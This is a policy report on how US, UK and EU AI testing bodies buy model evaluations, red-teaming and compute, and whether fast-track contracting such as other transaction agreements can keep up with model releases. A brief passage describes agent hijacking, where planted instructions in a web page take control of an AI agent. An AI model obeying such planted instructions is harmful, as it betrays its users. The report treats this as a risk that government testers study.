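# Whether governments can buy AI evaluation and oversight as fast as AI changes

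## What governments buy to oversee AI, and how fast AI changes

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These bodies do some of the work with their own staff and pay outsiders for the rest. They mainly buy model evaluations, red-teaming and computing power (compute). AI companies replace their models within months, while an ordinary public contract can take a year or more to sign. It is not clear that faster procurement would solve this problem.

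### The three purchases

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it, and scores every model the same way. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, planned a purchase of this kind in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the tender was worth €9,080,000 and had six lots, meaning parts for which firms bid separately. Five lots each covered a risk:

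- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

For these, the Office wanted workshops, evaluation tools, a standard procedure for assessing risk, and continuing monitoring. The sixth lot was for software and infrastructure to run many different tests on models. So most of the money was meant for tools to produce test results, which may outlast any one model.

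The methods themselves are still unsettled. An uplift evaluation, for example, measures how much more people can accomplish with an AI model than without it. The US testing center was still asking for public comment on a draft about how to run such evaluations on November 24, 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) records. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, and "SI" is explained below.)

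In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model on purpose to make it fail or misbehave. Unlike evaluators, who keep to a task list, red-teamers change their approach until something breaks. The US center has an Agent Security team that does this work by hand and with automated tools, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The team tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One risk it studies is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page. A government without such a team has to hire red-teamers or license their software. It mainly gets a list of weaknesses, which starts to go out of date as soon as the developer patches or replaces the model.

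Both kinds of testing use compute. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, reports what it cost to run that model through one test in September 2026. The test cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at the medium setting, because the model needed more moves to solve each puzzle at the medium setting. These figures cover only using a model through its developer's service. An institute that wants to run a downloadable model itself, or retrain one to see what it can do without its safeguards, also has to rent or own processors.

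### Who buys, and what each may require of AI companies

The American buyer is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a research unit at NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. The name reflects the federal government's decision to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI), which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

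CAISSI, a center at NIST, cannot order a company to hand over a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks, and describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), kept the voluntary approach. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The order expressly creates no license or permit.

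The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The US government can evidently compel a leading developer to act, but it did so outside the voluntary scheme.

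Two other facts complicate purchases by the US government. The White House completed the testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so firms that wanted to sell tests to fit the framework had no public text to work from. It has also become less clear who sets CAISSI's priorities. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

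The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 without a statute of its own, so it too has needed companies' consent to test their models before release.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. Its tender cited Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 89 covers monitoring. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and may demand access to the model. Under Article 93, it may ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Tests that CAISI or UK AISI pays for feed into advice and negotiation, but a test that the Office pays for could become evidence against a company with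 the lawyers to contest it. The Office's suppliers therefore have to document their methods and be free of conflicts of interest, and both take time to check.

### The stages of a public purchase

A purchase begins when someone in an agency identifies a need that the agency cannot meet alone. Officials then write a requirement, which describes what the supplier must deliver and how the agency will judge it. They study the market and publish a solicitation, which invites suppliers to bid. They make an award by scoring the offers, negotiating, obtaining internal approval and signing a contract. The supplier then delivers the work. At renewal, toward the end of the term, the agency extends the contract, holds a new competition or leaves.

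*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is the fullest recent account of what takes time when the US government buys AI. It was published in April by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases in depth. None of the 13 was made by a safety institute, but they reflect the rules and habits of the government that CAISI belongs to, and CAISI's parent, the Department of Commerce, was one of the five agencies.

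Much of the delay comes early in the buying process. All five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to data scientists and software engineers, who can turn a need into a requirement. NIST officials added that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, which makes it hard to define a good result. Agencies must also follow rules on market research before they issue a solicitation. At the award stage, a team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing among bidders because it lacked technical expertise, and contract approval there can take up to a year.

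Agencies face further delays after they sign a contract. Federal guidance tells them to obtain an official authorization before they put an AI system into operation, and to test it on data that the vendor cannot see. Renewing the contract is also slower if the first one did not make clear who owns the data. Officials at Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff on data ownership alone. Afterward, they said they needed more training.

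Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that standard contracts, those under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), can take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. The two-year figure comes from interviews and is not an average, and GAO warns that its sample of purchases does not represent the whole government. Still, officials at all five agencies described the traditional time frames as a poor match for the speed of AI development.

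### The pace of the models

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test whose bill appears above, show how quickly AI models improved in 2026. The test puts a model into simple games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. On September 3, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In November, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the same setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

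An agency that decided in March 2026 to buy a test of this kind and needed the full two years would sign the contract in March 2028. The test went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in the first eight months of that period.

ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at unfamiliar puzzles and provides little direct evidence about weapons or hacking, so it indicates only the general pace of AI progress. The scores also depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6%, at the same reasoning level, with a setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported a similar jump for an older model in July. A government contract that leaves the setup open risks producing results that nobody can compare, but fixing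 the setup at signature may lead the supplier to underestimate models a few months later.

New models also arrive faster than they used to. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. That is about one every two weeks. If all four qualified for the American 30-day review and Google used the whole period, the government would be testing about two Google models at any time.

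### Four tests for a way of buying

Governments have quicker ways to buy than the standard contract. One is the US other transaction agreement (OTA), which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Whether a route suits AI oversight depends on how fast it is, how much it wastes, how far it locks the government in to one supplier, and how much oversight the purchase itself gets.

People who argue about the speed of procurement often mean different things by it. Time to award runs from when an agency has a need to when it signs a contract. Time to useful result runs from the same need to when an official can act on what the supplier found. Agencies can shorten the first without shortening the second, and this seems to have happened in some of GAO's cases. To get new capabilities as quickly as possible, the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements. Officials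 then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the program depended on, and they had to write performance measures into later contracts. Veterans Affairs bought software to detect signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, but retired it in January 2023 before it entered production. That purchase produced no useful result, so its time to award hardly matters.

The difference is even greater for model evaluations, because their results can be useful for such a short time. An evaluator can make use of a 30-day review before release only if it already has a contract, security clearances and compute on the day the review opens. Even a very fast purchase that begins that day will probably finish too late. The Federation of American Scientists used this point in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to support its proposal that federally funded research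 centers check the government's assessments of AI models. It conceded that another assessor adds time, but noted that these centers already work under Defense Department contracts and have the secure buildings and technical staff.

Waste means paying for something that does not work, that nobody uses, or that costs far more than it should. The Army turned down an offer of AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees. A buyer that was in a hurry, or had nobody who knew the market, might have accepted.

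Lock-in means that a buyer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much or take too long. In a young market, that supplier may also fall behind. An official at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, compared the present to the early 2000s and advised agencies not to commit to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that Google displaced.

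Oversight of a purchase here means that the agency can hold the supplier to its promises, and that auditors, legislators and the public can see what the government bought and on what terms. Of the tests used here, this is the one that buying quickly most easily undermines. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help local communities draft plans for reducing the harm from natural disasters. It could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it placed the order under an existing one. Under that contract's terms, officials could not require the vendor to test the system after the award, and by February 2026 the agency had stopped using it.

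## How the fast-track buying mechanisms work

Every fast-track mechanism shortens or skips at least one stage of an ordinary purchase, and how much it helps depends on which stage is causing the delay. Skipping negotiation, for example, does little for an agency that has spent six months trying to write its requirement. Most of the mechanisms come from American defense buying, where the other transaction agreement (OTA) is the best known. Civilian American agencies, the United Kingdom and the European Union have their own, usually with narrower conditions.

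### The prototype agreement

American agencies normally pay outsiders through a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. An "other transaction" agreement (OTA) is roughly any agreement that is none of these. NASA was the first agency with the power to sign OTAs, which it got around 1960 (IBM Center for The Business of Government, *Other Transactions Authorities*, 2021). The military got the power in 1989, when Congress temporarily let the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, use OTAs for research projects. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) recounts that Congress later made the power permanent, gave it to the whole Defense Department and extended it to prototypes and production. The department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

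OTAs are generally exempt from federal procurement laws and regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). A standard contract comes with a large set of prewritten clauses, while an OTA starts from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." An agreements officer, a government official specially trained and authorized to sign OTAs, negotiates with the firm over who will own the intellectual property, what cost records the firm must keep, when it gets paid and how either side can leave. Firms that rarely work for the government have told GAO that they stay away because of intellectual property rules, long waits for an award and the need to set up a separate accounting system for government work. An AI evaluator might care most about ownership, because a held-out test, which its owner keeps secret so that no model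 can have trained on it, is much less useful once copies circulate. An OTA lets the evaluator negotiate over who may see the test.

An official using an OTA has to remember to ask for protections that the FAR supplies automatically. Kwastel and Murphy (2026), writing for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, want the Pentagon to use OTAs more widely. But in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority to Support the Pivot*, they concede that OTAs take more tailoring than standard contracts, and that the FAR already had rapid procedures with standard clauses for commercial products. A buyer of ordinary cloud computing may therefore lose time by choosing an OTA.

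Congress did not leave the page entirely blank. The conditions for prototype OTAs are in section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the project must be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving equipment that it uses or plans to acquire. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

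- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the project's cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

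"Nontraditional" firms are those that have not, in the past year, worked for the department under its full cost-accounting rules. GAO counts Microsoft among them. Most AI companies and nearly all independent evaluators would probably meet one of the first two conditions without special effort.

Larger agreements need more senior approval. For a prototype project expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the buying office must find in writing that an OTA is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find it essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days ahead. The directors of DARPA and two other defense agencies make both findings for their own projects. In July 2025 the department signed OTAs with four leading AI companies,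 each worth up to $200 million, according to GAO. An ordinary agreements officer could sign a purchase the size of the EU AI Office's €9 million tender, which is far below the first threshold.

Whatever the price, the department must use competition to award prototype agreements "to the maximum extent practicable," and both sides must follow the ethics rules for federal procurement. If an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million, it must let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the participants' records for up to three years after the last payment. But a firm is exempt if, in the year before, it signed no other agreement giving the government audit access. This exemption can cover a start-up with no government business, the kind of supplier OTAs are meant to attract. The neighboring section of the U.S. Code, on research OTAs, also shields certain information from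 public-records requests for five years.

The law defines a prototype broadly, to include a proof of concept, a model, a process and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." The first version of an AI test suite would easily qualify. Running the same tests on new models for a third year looks more like a routine service, and an agency would probably find it harder to justify a new prototype agreement for that work.

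A Pentagon regulation from 2000 is narrower than the statute and still limits prototype OTAs to projects relevant to weapons or weapon systems. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a June 2025 case about an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims said in a footnote that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded if the losing bidder had raised it. Kwastel and Murphy treat the footnote as a warning and urge the department to rescind the regulation. A military buyer of AI testing software would run the same risk, because that software is not a weapon either.

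### The follow-on production award

The largest shortcut is that once a prototype works, the department can buy it in quantity from the same firm without holding another competition. It may use either a second OTA or a standard contract.

The department can make a follow-on award only if it chose the participants through a competition and they successfully completed the prototype. It may skip competition for the prototype if competition is not practicable, but it then cannot make a follow-on award. The four conditions on who takes part do not apply again to the follow-on award. For an award expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find that the authority is essential to critical national security objectives and must tell Congress when using it.

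Congress has loosened these rules in stages. In December 2022 it let the department make a follow-on award even if the original request for proposals did not mention one. A firm could therefore decline to bid on a small prototype and learn only later that a large production contract came with it. In December 2024 Congress added that a single prototype can lead to several separate awards, and that "production" includes sustaining a prototype or otherwise putting its results to continued use. That wording seems broad enough to cover a working test platform that the supplier keeps up to date.

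The statute does not define successful completion, so the department judges it. The department can compare a vehicle's or radio's performance with a specification, but NIST officials told GAO that AI testing has no such settled measure. A test suite that runs without errors may still measure the wrong thing. A buyer that wants to use a follow-on award for evaluations would need to write its measure of success into the first agreement, before either side knows the results.

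### Consortia and commercial solutions openings

A consortium is a standing group of firms, universities and nonprofits that work in one area of technology. The government signs an OTA that covers the group. When an agency needs something, the consortium's manager, usually a nonprofit, sends its request for proposals to the members. The government selects a proposal and pays for the project through the existing agreement. It also pays the manager, which may do market research and recruit members. GAO found that about half of the money the Defense Department committed to prototype OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went through consortia.

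Using a consortium doesn't waive any legal requirements, so prototype projects must still meet the conditions in section 4022. The agency doesn't have to find firms and draft basic terms each time, but its request goes only to members. That may matter little in a large consortium. The Aviation and Missile Technology Consortium, for example, had 1,262 members, 83 percent of them nontraditional contractors. But AI evaluation is a much newer field, and a good evaluator might not have joined the relevant consortium or even heard of it. If a member's prototype succeeds, the department can make a follow-on award without waiting for the consortium's other projects to finish. Defense officials say the department typically signs the production agreement directly with that member.

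In a commercial solutions opening, an agency invites offers by publishing a problem without specifying the solution. Firms reply with short descriptions of what they have or could adapt. Officials invite the most promising firms to present, then ask one or more for a full proposal and negotiate. The resulting agreement can be an OTA or a fixed-price standard contract. Federal law treats the process as competitive.

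An opening mainly removes the need to write a detailed requirement. This is attractive for AI because all five agencies that GAO interviewed in 2026 lacked enough technical staff to define one. The shortage still matters at the next step, when someone has to tell a sound evaluation method from a well-presented bad one. This may be harder when every firm has proposed something different.

### Defense acquisition pathways

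The Pentagon also speeds up purchases by changing its internal procedures. Since January 2020 it has sorted programs into six acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews, cost and schedule goals, and paperwork. The major capability pathway, for complex weapons, takes a program through technology development, system development and production, with a major review between phases. Three of the other pathways are meant for speed.

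The urgent capability pathway serves needs that arise in current operations and aims to field a solution within two years. The middle tier has two branches. Rapid prototyping is meant to demonstrate a new capability in an operational setting within five years. Rapid fielding is for mature technology, and production should begin within six months and fielding should finish within five years. When Congress created the middle tier in 2015, it exempted its programs from the Pentagon's ordinary process for validating requirements. The software pathway replaces one big delivery with frequent small ones, and the first usable version is due within about a year.

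A pathway determines how the department manages a program, while a contract or OTA sets the terms with the supplier. The two choices are largely independent. In 2018 the Army began an air-defense vehicle program on the urgent capability pathway and paid for the prototypes with OTAs, then bought the remaining vehicles under a standard contract. A Space Force project to control missile-warning satellites combines rapid prototyping with OTAs, and officials plan to move it to the software pathway later. They have left open whether production will use another OTA or a standard contract.

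Neither CAISSI nor its British and European counterparts have such pathways, but they could still run into the same problem. Signing an OTA changes the terms with a supplier but not the agency's own legal, security and budget reviews. At Veterans Affairs, where contract approval can take up to a year, a more flexible agreement would not by itself have removed the required approvals.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

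In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for OTAs in science, technology and prototyping programs, where he judged it appropriate. The government went further in 2025. In a March 6 memorandum, the secretary ordered the department to use commercial solutions openings and OTAs by default to invite offers and make awards on the software pathway, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. (DoW is the Department of War, the Defense Department's current name.) GAO describes this memorandum as the one exception to the rule that contracting officers choose whichever kind of agreement suits the purchase. On April 9, an executive order gave first preference to commercial products across defense buying and a general preference to OTAs.

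In November 2025 the department followed with an acquisition strategy and a memorandum on delivering new equipment faster. PilieroMazza's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* discusses the memorandum. The strategy makes commercial products and services the default and calls for OTAs for prototypes and follow-on production where appropriate. By then the department was using OTAs well beyond software. In May 2025 it had asked industry for prototype proposals under an OTA for a nuclear-capable cruise missile launched from ships or submarines, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

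A president or a secretary can tell officials to prefer OTAs, but only Congress can widen the statute, and it changed little that matters here. Two bills, the SPEED Act and the FoRGED Act, would have opened OTAs to more firms and made it easier to move from prototype to production. Kwastel and Murphy found that these provisions do not appear to have survived into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of section 4022 updated in September 2026, lists only one amendment from 2025, which corrected the spelling of "Undersecretary."

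Congress created a new OTA power for building and repairing military facilities. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it covers work from planning and design through construction and does not require a prototype. *Marks Memo Includes Guidance for Broader Acquisition Flexibility* (2026), from the Association of Defense Communities, reports that the Pentagon put the power into effect with a memorandum in April 2026. The fiscal 2026 act also widened what the Pentagon may buy for experiments. Neither change lets the Pentagon buy a finished commercial AI test through an OTA.

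Kwastel and Murphy propose closing that gap with a new section of law. It would let the department sign OTAs for purely commercial purchases, with no requirement for research or a prototype and no conditions on who takes part. A "recent and relevant" earlier competition could replace a new one. They argue that the administration has ordered officials to buy commercial products through a mechanism whose legal basis is still research and prototyping. But those conditions are most of what separates an OTA from a general exemption from procurement law. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that some analysts and officials worried Congress might restrict the authority if the department seemed to abuse it. Ordinary law already has quick procedures for commercial products, so the case for the new section depends on how much faster it would be. Kwastel and Murphy leave that comparison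 for another paper.

The ordinary rules are changing too. Another executive order of April 2025 directed officials to cut the FAR back to provisions required by statute or otherwise necessary for a simple, effective procurement system or for economic and national security. Agencies are applying the new text before the formal rules are issued. The Pentagon's first 31 departures from the old text took effect on February 1, 2026, according to HKA's *U.S. Department of War Memo*, with formal proposals and public comment to follow during the year. Older comparisons between OTAs and the FAR may therefore overstate the current difference.

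### Quick routes under ordinary American rules

Small purchases have long had lighter rules. Simplified acquisition lets an agency ask a few firms for quotations, compare them informally and issue a purchase order. Since October 2025 the general limit has been $350,000, and for many commercial products and services it is $9 million. Officials can usually make purchases of up to $15,000 without asking for competing quotations. GPT-6 Astra's test run on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than $50,000, so an agency could pay for a similar run through simplified acquisition without needing an OTA.

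An agency can settle the terms of repeated purchases in advance with a basic ordering agreement, which describes the goods or services, the clauses that will apply and the method for setting prices. The agreement commits no money and is not a contract, but each later order becomes one. The parties save time by not renegotiating the same clauses, though the agency must still compete each order unless an exception applies. If an evaluator has to be ready whenever a developer offers early access to a model, having the terms already agreed could help more than a shorter competition.

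Blanket purchase agreements are similar but can also include prices. Agencies can set them up under the Federal Supply Schedule, the General Services Administration's catalogs of preapproved vendors. Agencies can also order under an indefinite-delivery contract, which they use when they don't yet know how much they will need or when. GAO notes that recent changes to the FAR require agencies to use these shared contracts in certain circumstances. But an order has to fit within the contract above it, which is how the Federal Emergency Management Agency ended up with an AI tool but could not make the vendor test it.

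### British and European routes

UK AISI belongs to a government department, so it buys under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Dynamic purchasing systems come from the older rules, and existing ones must end by February 2029. A central buyer publishes entry criteria, and any supplier that meets them can join at any time. A department can then skip screening suppliers, but it must still invite everyone in the relevant category to bid. It may close the competition after as little as ten days. The Act replaces these systems with "dynamic markets," which work in much the same way.

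The Act allows a direct award, without competition, only on listed grounds. One covers prototypes and other novel goods or services that the supplier develops at the buyer's request, for testing or research. Another applies when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons and there is no reasonable alternative. A third is extreme urgency that the buyer neither caused nor could have foreseen. UK AISI would find it hard to argue that a new AI model was unforeseeable, since Google alone released four in seven weeks. In nearly all cases, the buyer must publish a notice before making a direct award.

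Britain's version of the follow-on award is stricter than the American one. A department may buy similar goods or services from the same supplier without a new competition if it awarded the first contract competitively within the past five years and announced then that it might buy again this way. The United States dropped its announcement requirement in 2022.

Buyers have the most freedom when they are buying research. The Act fully exempts contracts for research and development services if the work is meant to benefit the public and the contract does not also cover goods or works. Developing a new way to measure whether a model deceives its users would seem to qualify, but running a finished test every month probably would not. Renting processors does not count as research just because researchers will use them.

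The EU AI Office buys under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending by the EU institutions. In a negotiated procedure without prior publication, the Commission approaches one or more firms directly. It may do this when only one firm can supply what it needs, when an open call has drawn no suitable offers, or when it faces extreme urgency that it could not have foreseen. Low-value contracts have lighter rules. In a competitive procedure with negotiation, the Commission still advertises and selects candidates, but can then negotiate with them to improve their offers. This suits a buyer that cannot fully describe what it wants, although the talks take time. Neither the British nor the EU rules let a buyer draw up the terms of a covered purchase from scratch, as some American buyers can.

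### Agreements with laboratories and intermediaries

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a federal laboratory work with a company without buying anything from it, so the FAR, including its competition rules, does not apply. Both parties can contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the company can contribute money. The laboratory can protect some of the results from disclosure for up to five years. A CRADA would suit an AI developer that wants a government laboratory to study its model, but not a small evaluation firm that needs to be paid.

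Under a partnership intermediary agreement, a laboratory pays a nonprofit, or a state or local body, to connect it with small firms and universities so that technology can move into and out of the laboratory. According to GAO, the Air Force used one with the Wright Brothers Institute while developing a chatbot, and ordered expert help to assess technologies and analyze problems. An intermediary can quickly find evaluators and organize trials, but a laboratory that wants a long-term supplier will usually need a separate contract.

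### Which civilian agencies can sign OTAs

An agency can sign OTAs only if Congress has given it the power. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* lists the holders. These are the civilian and intelligence bodies on the list that seem most relevant to testing AI:

| Body | What its OTAs may cover |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Research, development and demonstration |
| Department of Homeland Security | Prototype projects, on the defense model |
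| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Research and prototype projects |
| National Science Foundation | Work of its technology and innovation directorate |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | The work of the office |
| Department of Commerce | "No limitations or restrictions" |

The Commerce entry is misleading, which matters because NIST is part of that department. MITRE cites section 4659 of title 15, but the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* grants the power only for the department's responsibilities "under this chapter," which is about semiconductors. NIST's chip research office does use it. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) invites short white papers, asks the best applicants for detailed proposals and negotiates an OTA with each winner. Projects should cost at least $10 million, and the announcement excludes general uses of AI not directly related to advanced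 microelectronics. CAISI could not use this mechanism to pay for tests of chatbots or coding agents.

NIST has a second power that is missing from MITRE's list. Under 15 U.S.C. § 272(b)(4), it may enter into contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" when its work requires them, on terms it finds appropriate. Congress added "other transactions" on August 9, 2022. The earlier version mentioned only contracts, cooperative research arrangements, grants and cooperative agreements.

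NIST can already sign OTAs, including outside the chip program. Its authority is broader than the Pentagon's in several respects. The paragraph of law that grants it does not require a prototype, a nontraditional contractor or cost sharing, and it sets no approval levels based on price. Because the paragraph has no competition rule of its own, follow-on awards do not need a special exception. NIST could in principle use one OTA to develop an evaluation and then keep paying for it as a service.

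The main legal limit is that the agreement must further the purposes of NIST's chapter of the law. Those purposes include developing methods for testing systems, "including those used by the Federal Government," and NIST may also research standards and test methods for computers. Paying a firm to design an AI evaluation easily fits these purposes. Paying it to test a particular company's model before release is somewhat harder to justify, though NIST may also undertake activities similar to those the section lists. The text does not specifically exclude AI testing.

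When Congress made the 2022 change, it also required the Secretary of Commerce to report each year to four congressional committees on when and why NIST used the power, why it was necessary, and how the department ensured oversight. The requirement is in a note to section 272, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Legislators get these reports after the fact, without the advance notice that the Pentagon must give for its largest prototypes.

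The remaining obstacles are practical. MITRE points out that a contracting officer needs separate authority to sign OTAs, so CAISI would have to borrow such an officer from elsewhere in NIST or get its own. The power to use OTAs belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, so CAISI's staff would not automatically keep it if their work moved to the White House. Within the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director has its own OTA power, but another office would have to find such a power or buy through an agency that has one.

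## Three answers to whether faster buying would help

CAISI's parent, NIST, has been able to sign OTAs since 2022, so the center can already use flexible contracting. Whether that would help depends on what is slowing the government down, and people disagree about that. Some blame the contracting rules and want to free more agencies from them. Others think the rules protect the buyer, and that an agency without them will overpay for things nobody can check. Still others see contracts as a minor problem compared with shortages of money, staff and access to AI models. Nearly all of these writers are American, and most have in mind agencies that buy AI to use it, so their arguments need some adapting to fit an agency that buys tests of AI.

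### Contracting rules as the obstacle

Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal buying rules delay AI projects or stop them altogether. The delays get worse when a supplier doesn't know the rules, and most commercial AI developers don't. Some firms never bid because the rules are so complex. AI also advances so quickly that a few months' delay can make a purchase obsolete. Mahmood wants Congress to give every federal agency the power to sign OTAs.

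The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the president, made a different argument that fits AI testing better. Its *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) starts from the fact that an AI system can perform much worse in a new setting. A buyer therefore has to observe the system where it will be used and then revise the criteria for judging it. The committee calls this "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" under the FAR. With an OTA, an agency can try a product, revise its criteria, and drop the product if it fails. The committee's main example is Tradewind, a Pentagon program for buying AI, which typically awarded prototype agreements within 30 to 60 days.

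A safety institute is in much the same position. There are no settled AI tests to order, so it will probably learn what it needs partly by watching early versions fail.

But NAIAC blamed the rules only in part. It quoted the director of the Department of Homeland Security's procurement innovation lab, who called the FAR "extremely flexible" and said that agencies' own cultures and policies make it burdensome. The lab helps contracting staff try unfamiliar methods and records the results. With its help, the Food and Drug Administration awarded a software contract in 94 days, when such purchases typically take more than 180. An Army contracting office cut 60 pages and three months of required reviews from its internal guidance, and neither it nor the FDA seems to have needed a new law.

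Contracting staff often leave such options unused because they fear legal challenges from losing bidders, public criticism and damage to their careers. Potts, in *Broken Buying* (2026), a study of state and local purchasing, describes how the threat of a lawsuit pushes officials to read the rules strictly even where the law leaves them a choice. Officials who don't use the freedom they have may not use more of it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to spread OTAs. William Roberts, a witness at a 2023 Senate hearing whom NAIAC quotes, thought very few contracting offices would take up additional powers without better training.

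NAIAC recommended OTA authority for three or more civilian agencies but, unlike Mahmood, attached conditions. Each agency would have to work out good practices for buying AI, document them and share them through a lab. It would also need a plan for tracking its agreements before it received the authority. The committee suggested starting with agencies that have a lab but no OTA authority, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs.

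Neither proposal would change much for CAISSI. NIST has the authority, and the Department of Commerce already has a lab. Mahmood himself names two barriers to the center's success: it is short of money and staff, and it lacks a focused mission. He does not list contracting as a barrier.

Mahmood also describes a delay at the Pentagon that OTAs would not fix. Congress labels the department's money as research, procurement or maintenance, and these labels come from budget law, so they apply whichever kind of agreement an official signs. Software teams do all three kinds of work at once, so officials may need three kinds of money for one product. Mahmood reports that this routinely delays AI and software purchases by months. He wants Congress to let the Pentagon buy AI with unlabeled funds.

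An older argument about what procurement is for underlies these proposals. Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor who once ran federal procurement policy, argued one side of it in Nextgov's *Assessing our goals* (2002). A company's goal is profit, he wrote, and honest accounting limits how it may pursue that goal. Similarly, an agency's goal is to get good products and a good deal for taxpayers, while transparency and integrity are limits. He thought a government devoted to the limits would attract only "dullards."

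Some economic research supports Kelman's side. Potts cites a 2022 study by Bosio and colleagues, which found that restricting officials' freedom makes purchasing worse in countries with a capable public sector, such as the United States. This may not carry over to AI, because a government that is good at buying in general may still lack the technical staff to buy AI tests well.

### Speed at the cost of control

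Kelman was answering Steven Schooner, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who ranked the aims the other way around. Schooner puts transparency, integrity and competition first because they assure the public that the government is spending its money wisely. Today's critics of OTAs mostly share that ranking, but they also argue that a buyer who gives up these protections gets worse products.

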